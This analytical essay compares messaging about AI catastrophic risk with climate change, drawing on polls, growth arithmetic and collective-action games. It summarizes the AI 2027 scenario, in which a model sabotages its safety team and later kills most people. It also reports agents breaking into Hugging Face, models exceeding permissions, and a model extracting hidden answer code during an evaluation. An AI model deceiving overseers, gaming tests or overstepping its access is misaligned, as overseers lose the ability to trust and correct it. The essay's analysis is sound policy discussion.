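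None of these questions measures belief in catastrophic AI risk. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI could threaten civilization (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023), but a person may agree that it "could" while expecting AI to be mostly useful. Someone else may be very worried about AI's effect on their job or their child's homework and never have thought about extinction. A partisan gap in general concern is therefore a poor guide to any gap in concern about extinction, which could be larger, smaller or reversed.

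### Polls from the autumn of 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans soon after Trump's posts of 14 September. Between 18 and 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In early October, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC published a poll in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so.

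Comparing the 24 points in YouGov's poll with the 2 points that Eom and colleagues found a year earlier doesn't show that Trump's posts divided the public. The two teams used different samples and wording, and Pew's series shows that the parties were already moving apart before September. To isolate the effect of the posts, a pollster would need answers to the same question, broken down by party, from just before and just after them. Pew, which has the best series, last asked in June.

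After the posts, the parties still agreed on the question closest to loss of control. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. They disagreed more about other goals. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm. The agreement on human control is encouraging for advocates, but the question included no trade-off, and few people would say they opposed human control. In December 2025, Fox's pollsters did include a trade-off, asking voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Even then, 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Majorities of every group agreed,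 though support was higher among Democrats and liberals than among Republicans and conservatives.

AI's general popularity may have recovered a little. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably in the first days of October, compared with 42 and 51 per cent in September. This one-month change in a single poll could easily be noise. Republicans viewed AI more favourably than the public as a whole.

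Voters do not yet clearly prefer either party on AI. In an April Fox poll, respondents preferred the Democrats on the issue by 51 to 46 per cent, which was within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll in September, and Navigator found a small Democratic one in October. In NBC's poll the parties were one point apart, and a third of voters thought both inadequate.

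AI could become a Democratic cause before the next presidential election. Hart Research interviewed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states between 26 October and 3 November. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reports in *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"* that 83 per cent wanted the party's next presidential candidate to refuse money from AI companies, and 88 per cent wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year. These results give candidates a reason to take up the issue. However, the poll included no Republicans, so it can't be used to measure a partisan gap, and strategists discussed the results at an event hosted by a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

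### The gap on global warming, worked out

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from April 2026 in which researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked 930 registered voters how high a priority global warming should be for the president and Congress. The share who answered "high" or "very high" was 84 per cent among liberal Democrats, 70 per cent among moderate and conservative Democrats, 36 per cent among liberal and moderate Republicans, and 11 per cent among conservative Republicans.

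A figure for each party requires an average that gives the larger group more weight. The sample had 229 liberal Democrats and 183 other Democrats:

(84 × 229 + 70 × 183) ÷ 412 ≈ 78 per cent

It had 123 liberal or moderate Republicans and 274 conservative ones:

(36 × 123 + 11 × 274) ÷ 397 ≈ 19 per cent

The gap is 78 − 19 = 59 points. Both figures are averages over the people interviewed, not weighted to match the population, so the exact gap may differ by a point or two. Sampling error adds roughly 7 points either way, but both uncertainties are small compared with the gap.

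Calling an issue a priority for Congress is not quite the same as being concerned about it, so a fairer comparison needs similar wording on both subjects. In March 2026, 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans told Pew they wanted more federal action on climate change, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Annenberg's question about whether government has done too little on AI is a close match. The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos question about household jobs, with results by party from The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026). Ipsos (2026) gives a sample of 4,531 and a margin of error of under 3 points for each party.

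| Answer | Source and date of interviews or report | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming should be a high or very high priority | Leiserowitz and colleagues, April 2026 | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| The federal government should do more on climate change | Insurance Journal, March 2026 | 87 | 31 | 56 |
| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |
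| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Worried that AI will take a job in the household | The Star, June 2026 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41 | 36 | 5 |
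| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49 | 47 | 2 |

The best-matched survey questions on climate and AI are about whether government should do more. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 56 points on climate and 22 on AI, and Republicans' answers account for about four-fifths of the difference between the two gaps. Democrats want more government action on both subjects at similar rates, but Republicans are almost twice as likely to want it on AI as on climate. This is a strong practical reason not to introduce AI to Republicans as the next climate change.

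The smaller party gaps on AI can change easily. Annenberg's two reports on the spring interviews assigned some of the same respondents to different parties, and this alone changed the gap in expecting AI to have a negative impact from 12 points to 7. If an advocate cites a 7-point gap, the next poll could show a gap of 2 or 12 points.

Pollsters also recruit people differently, so a survey that covers both subjects makes a cleaner comparison. In the University of Chicago's *Americans' Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change*, a poll from Trump's second term, the parties were again several times further apart on climate than on AI. They differed by 30 to 37 points on policies such as limits on power-plant emissions. On whether AI will do more harm than good, they differed by 6 points for the economy, 7 for respondents personally and 9 for the environment.

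### Do the same people worry about both?

Party averages do not show whether the Democrats who worry about AI are the same ones who worry about warming. If they are, the climate analogy reaches people who already care about AI, but if not, it may put off people who would otherwise listen to warnings about AI.

If the Annenberg and Pew samples represent both parties accurately, 58 per cent of Republicans want more regulation of AI and 31 per cent want more action on climate. Even if all of that 31 per cent also want more AI regulation, another 27 per cent of Republicans want it without wanting more action on climate. Among Democrats, 80 per cent want more AI regulation and 87 per cent want more action on climate, so at least 67 per cent must want both.

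A correlation measures how closely two answers go together, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). The Republican percentages only narrow the correlation between the two views among Republicans to somewhere between about −0.79 and 0.57.

A correlation across the whole public would be easier to find but also easier to misread. If the parties were equal in size, and concern about AI and concern about climate change were unrelated within each party, the party difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.14. In 2021, when Republicans were more concerned about AI, it would have produced a small negative correlation under the same assumptions. The national correlation could therefore change sign within five years even if nobody connected the two issues.

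There is little published evidence on individuals, and researchers have looked more at what predicts each attitude. Trust in science is an obvious candidate to predict both. The groups that trust climate scientists most also give warming the highest priority. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 93 per cent of liberal Democrats trust climate scientists, compared with 44 per cent of conservative Republicans. Eom and colleagues divided respondents by their general orientation to science, which covers trust in science as a source of knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and belief that science benefits society. Among those with a low orientation, 53 per cent thought AI very risky for society, compared with 44 per cent in the middle group and 48 per cent in the high group. Perceived benefits rose much more clearly, from 18 to 22 to 37 per cent.

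People who trust science are thus much more hopeful about AI, but not consistently more or less afraid of it. This counts against the idea that the audience for climate warnings will automatically accept AI warnings. The finding makes sense because AI scientists, unlike climate scientists, also build the thing they warn about. The comparison is limited because Eom and colleagues asked about risk in general rather than catastrophe and reported no results that combine party with orientation to science.

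Age may connect concern about AI and climate better than party does. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI's impact to be negative, against 30 per cent of those over 65. Young Republicans are also closer to Democrats on climate than older Republicans are. Insurance Journal reports that nearly half of right-leaning adults under 30 say the government does too little about climate change, compared with 21 per cent of Republicans over 50. Young Republicans may therefore be the most likely in their party to worry about both, and the climate comparison might alienate them least. This is a guess, because the age figures on AI combine both parties and young adults lean Democratic.

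Borwein et al. asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom they expected to win and lose from AI, then grouped them by similar patterns of answers. A significant portion saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These beliefs already correlated with people's politics, and predicted support for delaying job losses over helping workers adapt. The researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit such divisions. However, their question was about economic winners and losers, and someone may expect AI to be bad for workers without expecting it to escape control.

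Surveys from other countries do not show whether people who worry about AI also worry about the climate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research in several countries, finds that concern centres on jobs, privacy and loss of control. In Spain and Australia, people who saw AI as a threat to employment had more negative attitudes towards it. Tech Brew reports that, in Pew's worldwide figures, 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Concern about AI is therefore common well outside American party politics. Countries where the parties mostly agree on climate would be the best places to study whether the two concerns are linked, because party allegiance would confound the results less.

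### A survey that would settle it

Pollsters could answer most of the question with one questionnaire that asks the same people about climate change and AI in matching words. It would cover how worried they are, whether government does too little, whether they trust the companies involved, and whether they think the danger could kill a large part of humanity. Half the sample would get the climate questions first and the other half the AI questions first, because answers about one subject may affect answers about the other. Pollsters could measure general worry about AI with the scale from *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American study. Its respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes from 1 to 7, and their ratings were consistent enough to combine into one score.

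The pollsters should then calculate the correlation between climate concern and AI concern separately for Democrats and Republicans, so that party differences do not produce it. They should also ask about a few unrelated dangers, because generally anxious people may fear both AI and warming even if the two concerns are not linked. The analysis should also control for age, trust in science and news habits, which could influence both concerns.

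Researchers would need about 780 people per party in a perfectly random sample to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a weak correlation of 0.1. Annenberg's panel needs about two-thirds more people for the same precision, or roughly 1,300 per party, about twice what it has. Unstable answers would also make any correlation look weaker. Annenberg respondents' spring and summer answers about AI's future impact correlated at 0.64. If all of that instability were random error, a true correlation of 0.30 with climate concern would appear as 0.24, even if the climate question measured concern perfectly.

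The University of Chicago team already has answers on climate policy and AI from the same people, so it could publish the correlations within each party without new interviews. If Republicans who worry about AI care more about the climate than other Republicans do, comparing AI risk to climate change may be less risky than the party averages suggest. If they don't, advocates who use the comparison with Republicans are asking people who already agree with them about AI to care about climate change first.

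## Slow harm and sudden harm

The climate comparison can also mislead people who have no political objection to it. Most people think of warming as building up over a lifetime, so they may assume that AI will also leave governments time to watch the damage grow and respond. Whether this is a mistake depends on which danger the speaker means. Researchers have described both a fast and a slow loss of control, and climate change is much more like the slow one.

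### A loss of control within two years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the fast version as a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each AI model to speed up the research that produces the next one. The story draws on existing trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of progress in AI methods, compared with people working alone |
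|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solve well-defined coding problems very quickly | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Run experiments almost as well as top human experts (Agent-2) | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Outdo the best human coders, faster and cheaply (Agent-3) | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Outdo every human AI researcher (Agent-4) | About 50 times |

Training rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks but rewards honesty only where someone can check it, so the model ends up with goals nobody intended. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the public is furious, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using the model.

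The story then splits into two endings. In the darker one, the committee carries on because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and politicians and generals come to rely on Agent-5's advice. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

In the scenario, almost nobody notices the danger in 2028, when the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and people mock those who warned about AI. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival systems with a shared one, but it serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 that system secretly infects nearly everyone with biological weapons, then triggers them, killing most people within hours.

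Someone who pictures climate change will badly misjudge the pace of this scenario and look for the wrong warning signs. Climate damage becomes easier to see as warming continues, whereas in this scenario life keeps improving for most people until shortly before they die. The comparison is accurate in one respect, since in both cases people can pass a point of no return long before the worst harm arrives, as they would if an ice sheet began to melt unstoppably.

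The dates are less firm than the title suggests. When they published the story in April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates were later. In the interview podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, but he thinks working through specific possibilities is worth it. In the story, AI takes a year to go from being a good research engineer to being better than everyone at everything. The writers thought this could plausibly happen five times slower or faster, though even five years would be very quick compared with warming.

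### A loss of control with no date

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that markets and governments serve people tolerably well because they depend on them. Pay for work has made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders.

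In their scenario, companies replace workers with AI to avoid losing to competitors that do. People then earn less from work and matter less as customers. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to please voters, as is the case in some oil states now. Police forces and armies also use AI, which leaves fewer people in a position to disobey. AI systems also produce more of the news, stories and companionship that shape what people want.

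Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Citizens who have lost their jobs may ask the state to share out the profits from AI, but this makes them more dependent on the state at a time when it needs them less. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money on lobbying. All of this can happen even if each AI system does just what its owner asked. People might even get richer for a time while they lose influence, until AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

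This is much closer to climate change because it is also a collective-action problem. Someone who knows why countries struggle to cut emissions already understands a good part of the argument.

This scenario still differs from climate change in two important ways. Climate scientists can measure the temperature, but nobody has an agreed measure of how much influence people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major business decisions that AI systems make. The process also need not take a century, since "gradual" means only that there is no sudden jump. One of their charts shows wages rising for a while and then collapsing before AI has taken over all the work. A listener who expects the process to be as slow as climate change could therefore be too relaxed about this scenario as well.

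### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

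Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilization by itself, but together they leave it fragile. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons.

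Kasirzadeh also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who contrasts nuclear weapons with climate change. Nuclear weapons carry a small risk of sudden catastrophe, while climate change is certain to do some harm and the main question is how much. Nuclear weapons are therefore the better analogy for a speaker worried about a sudden AI takeover. Choosing an analogy is harder for *AI 2027*, in which people have probably lost control by the end of 2027 but live on until mid-2030, when most of them die within hours. The accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes also ends suddenly, so "slow like climate change" would describe only its build-up.

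In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. In their scenarios, he argues, feedback always makes things worse. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but their resistance leads to more surveillance. Jedlička thinks people will respond to what they expect AI to do, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. The first great disruption could then be a social conflict over AI, before the most powerful systems arrive.

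This is a fair criticism, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and argue that a government with advanced AI could stop it early. Climate history only partly supports Jedlička. Strikes, lawsuits and organized opposition have changed climate policy, but after more than three decades of argument they haven't caused the kind of sudden social break he has in mind.

### The arithmetic of pace

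Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, compared with the late nineteenth century. It is rising by 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. Per year, that is:

0.27 ÷ 10 = 0.027°C

Each year therefore adds about 2 per cent to the warming so far (0.027 ÷ 1.37). At a constant 0.027°C a year, warming would take about 51 years to double.

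The usual figure for AI comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task that a model completes half the time, or 80 per cent of the time. *AI 2027* cites a METR report in which this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024, and about every four months after that. Four months means three doublings a year:

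2 × 2 × 2 = 8

At this rate, the tasks get eight times longer each year. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* projects that long-term warming will reach 1.5°C in around four years unless countries make immediate and drastic emissions cuts. In four years at the faster pace, the task length would double 12 times, a 4,096-fold increase. A model that can now manage a task that takes a person one hour would then manage one that takes about two years of full-time work. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it went back to seven months, the same model would reach only about 116 hours, or three working weeks.

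Temperature is closely tied to climate damage, but task length measures what a model can do in a test, which may have little to do with whether anyone can control the model. An eightfold increase in task length each year would therefore not mean that AI risk grows eightfold.

The tests are also limited and becoming less reliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR's staff treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

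AI may be improving more slowly at real work than tests suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test designers favour tidy tasks with clear right answers, while jobs include many untidy ones. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research, in which the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR investigation at Anthropic that found capabilities advancing faster than between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was about twice as fast, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

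Both findings could be true, since a model can improve quickly on tests while companies struggle to use it for long, messy projects. The contrast with climate would hold even if progress were much slower than the trend suggests. If the length of real tasks that models can complete doubled only once a year, it would still grow 16-fold in the four years that warming takes to add about a tenth of a degree.

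### Straight lines and distant dangers

People are bad at judging exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. Most guessed far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

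Later research gives more reason to think that explaining the error helps. In March 2020 Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to imagine coronavirus cases rising in a straight line, and that warning them about this mistake increased their support for social distancing. None of these researchers asked about AI. Still, if people already tend to assume steady growth, comparing AI to a problem that grows by roughly the same amount each year seems likely to reinforce that assumption. The early weeks of the pandemic would illustrate doubling better, but Covid, too, is a politically charged example for American audiences.

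A danger can also seem distant because it will affect other people or other places. In a British survey, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) found that people who saw climate change as closer in time and place were generally more concerned about it. Worried people may also be quicker to see a danger as close, so this doesn't prove that making a danger seem closer makes people worry. The survey also found that people who expected serious harm in poor countries were more willing to act, so a distant danger can still motivate people.

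### Cliff edges

Climate change is not always slow. A flood or heatwave can kill thousands of people within weeks. The climate also has tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change keeps itself going even if the temperature stops rising.

Crossing a climate tipping point does not necessarily cause sudden harm. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points*, put the thresholds for both tropical coral reefs and the Greenland ice sheet at about 1.5°C. The reefs would die off over roughly a decade, but the ice sheet would take around 10,000 years to melt. Both thresholds are uncertain, and neither implies that civilization would fail at 1.5°C.

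Many people took the 1.5°C target to be a point beyond which disaster would come suddenly. *Notes from the other existential risk* grants that the number focused attention and gave campaigners a standard to hold governments to. After 2024, campaigners turned to the message that every fraction of a degree matters, which had always described the science better.

The Paris target of 1.5°C refers to long-term warming, not to a single year. According to Climate Change Tracker, the observed temperature fell back to 1.39°C in 2025, after El Niño and unusually warm Atlantic water had pushed up the 2024 figure. The threshold is not a cliff, since annual temperatures passed it in 2024, dropped below it in 2025 and are expected to pass it again around 2030.

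Talk about AGI's arrival date has the same weakness, and AGI also has no agreed definition. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra, which his company was launching, as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the dispute that followed. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a well-known reasoning test with specialized supporting software, but 62.7 per cent with the neutral version. The test's organizers added that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. If Brockman is right, AGI has already arrived, and most people noticed nothing different that week.

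*Notes from the other existential risk* tentatively suggests that AI may have no single point at which it turns from safe to dangerous. *AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt this, since its story includes a point of no return. But in that story people pass the point nine months after AI first outperforms the best human coders, and no announcement marks the moment. A speaker can say that a point of no return may exist without claiming to know when it would come.

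Some readers of "AI 2027" took the year in its title as a prediction of when AGI would arrive, and in November 2025 its writers added a note to correct them. If people are still firmly in charge in 2028, critics will probably call the scenario refuted, although the writers' median estimates for AGI at publication were later than 2027.

### Whether a disaster produces action

*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 did not lead to a response in proportion to the problem. It uses these examples to dispute the belief, held privately by some climate campaigners, that a big enough crisis would finally make governments act.

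Studies of public opinion mostly support this. Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016) found that Americans who had recently experienced extreme weather were slightly more concerned about climate change, but that older events made no difference. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) found that support for environmental ballot measures rose by five or six points in Californian neighbourhoods near wildfires, compared with those further away. The increase was almost entirely in Democratic areas, so partisanship may limit the effect of even a nearby fire on how people vote.

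Governments did respond to these disasters, but their responses dealt mainly with the damage and did little to cut emissions. After Sandy, Congress approved about $50 billion, mainly for relief and rebuilding. A few months after the floods in Pakistan, the UN climate conference agreed to set up a fund for poor countries damaged by climate change, with Pakistan leading the developing countries' negotiators.

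The nearest thing to such a disaster for AI was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by agents that OpenAI was testing. It killed nobody, yet some responses came quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the incident, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the safeguards of the public version, and Astra did so in none. This is encouraging if it holds up, but OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself. The test also resembles repairs after a hurricane, because OpenAI was checking for the failure that had just happened, and the next one may be different.

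Political responses were more mixed. In September the UN's AI panel published its brief on the break-in, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. The same month President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and then signed a voluntary safety accord. Nobody has shown how much of this the break-in caused. Its effect on public opinion is also unclear, because the autumn polls were taken after both the break-in and Trump's posts.

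*Notes from the other existential risk* says the news coverage followed a familiar sequence, from shock, to the reply that the agents had been running with their guardrails deliberately off, to other news. To explain this, the essay cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change requires a crisis, a movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to replace the old ones. By this account, AI safety has the ideas but not yet a broad movement.

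Drug safety is a more hopeful precedent than weather disasters. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had been struggling in Congress, but within months a stronger version became law. Investigators could trace the harm to one product, which they can't do with a flood, and Congress already had a bill to work from. Both could be true of a serious AI incident, and American legislators have already written several bills on advanced AI.

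Gradual disempowerment might never produce a shock, and people who wait for one before responding could lose the power to respond. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo is the shock, and the two endings differ because of what the committee does next. In the hopeful ending, its members vote six to four to slow down.

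## A few developers and billions of emitters

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten decides whether OpenBrain keeps using a dangerous model. No group that small could decide to stop warming, because billions of people burn fuel, heat buildings and eat meat. Both dangers are collective-action problems, but describing them only that way leaves out how many parties have to agree, which greatly affects whether they will.

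### A thousand players and five

Economists study such problems with a public-goods game. Each of n players chooses whether to hold back. A player who holds back loses c, and every player, including that one, receives b. The group gains from each act of restraint if nb is greater than c, but the player who holds back gains only if b is greater than c.

With 1,000 players, c = 1 and b = 0.01, one player's restraint gives the group a total benefit of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, ten times c. That player receives only 0.01 of the benefit, for a net loss of 0.99. If everyone holds back, each player ends up with 10 − 1 = 9, but a player who doesn't hold back while the other 999 do ends up with 9.99.

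With five players, c = 1 and b = 0.5, one player's restraint is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the group, but a player who holds back alone still loses 0.5. If all five hold back, each gets 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, but a player who cheats while the other four hold back gets 4 × 0.5 = 2.

Players gain by cheating in both games, so having fewer players doesn't remove the problem, but it makes cheating much easier to notice. One cheat cuts everyone else's result from 1.5 to 1 in a group of five, but only from 9 to 8.99 in a group of 1,000, where nobody would notice the drop without an inspector.

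Small numbers also help when the game is repeated. Suppose the players play every year and can respond to a cheat by no longer holding back themselves. Among five players, each one who retaliates lowers the cheat's payoff by 0.5 a year, so one is enough to cancel the gain from cheating and two turn it into a loss. Among 1,000, each retaliator lowers the cheat's payoff by only 0.01, so it takes 99 to cancel the gain. A small group can also start before everyone has joined. Three players out of five are better off holding back together even if the other two do nothing, whereas the large group needs 101 volunteers.

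The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured b or c for AI. The benefit is also 50 times larger in the small game, which accounts for part of the result. A larger benefit is reasonable if five players cause the whole harm, because each one's restraint then removes a big share of it. But the game includes only the players' gains. If the players are AI companies, everyone else is affected by the outcome but can't influence it in the game, which is a good argument for governments to step in.

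### What the Paris Agreement asks

The Paris Agreement of 2015 was written for a large number of participants. It obliges nearly every government to submit a plan for its own emissions every five years and to report on its progress. Governments choose their own targets, and nobody can fine a country that misses one. Outside experts review the reports, and every five years governments meet to assess their combined progress.

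Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest climate plans under the Paris Agreement, and the United States has left the agreement twice, both times under President Trump. The agreement's loose design has kept almost every other country in it. A stricter treaty would have needed a way to punish a large emitter, and no group of countries has been willing to do that.

### The 2026 calls to slow AI

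On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and more followed. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a set capability level.

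The signatories described their own collective-action problem. In their letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the two-player version of this problem in its headline and reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. The signatories made no promise about their own conduct, and they wanted the tools for slowing down to be used only if necessary.

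Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making models safe could greatly reduce the danger.

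His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed only to this step. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this needs government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

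Sam Altman said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own test.

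On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all this. The signatories do not promise to slow down, but they say it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

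| | Who must act | What they promise | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Nearly all governments | A plan for national emissions every five years, with a target each government chooses | Public reports, expert review, and a joint assessment every five years |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | The US government, with other countries | Nothing yet; the signatories request tools for slowing AI | The tools for checking are part of the request |
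| Amodei's plan (September 2026) | Frontier developers first, then governments | Anthropic promises access for evaluators; limits on pace depend on later agreements | Evaluators who work inside each company |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight; no limit on pace | Each company's own team, board committee and outside auditor |

### Checking the promises

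The AI accord has few members but even looser terms than Paris. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under Paris, governments report in a common format that anyone can read. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the AI accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who inspects it and, to a large extent, what the inspector looks for.

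The companies have at least set some dates since then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed with the White House to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by then. There is no stated penalty for missing a date, but the group has only six members, so the others will know if a company misses one.

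Evaluators inside the companies would probably be a better check than visiting auditors, because they could watch training as it happens. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the plan sound a little stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is a non-profit that can report a problem but cannot order anyone to fix it.

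Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race between a handful of unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the companies manage the remedy. He points out that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to enforce it. Having only a few developers makes restraint easier to organize, but it also makes it easier for them to divide up the market.

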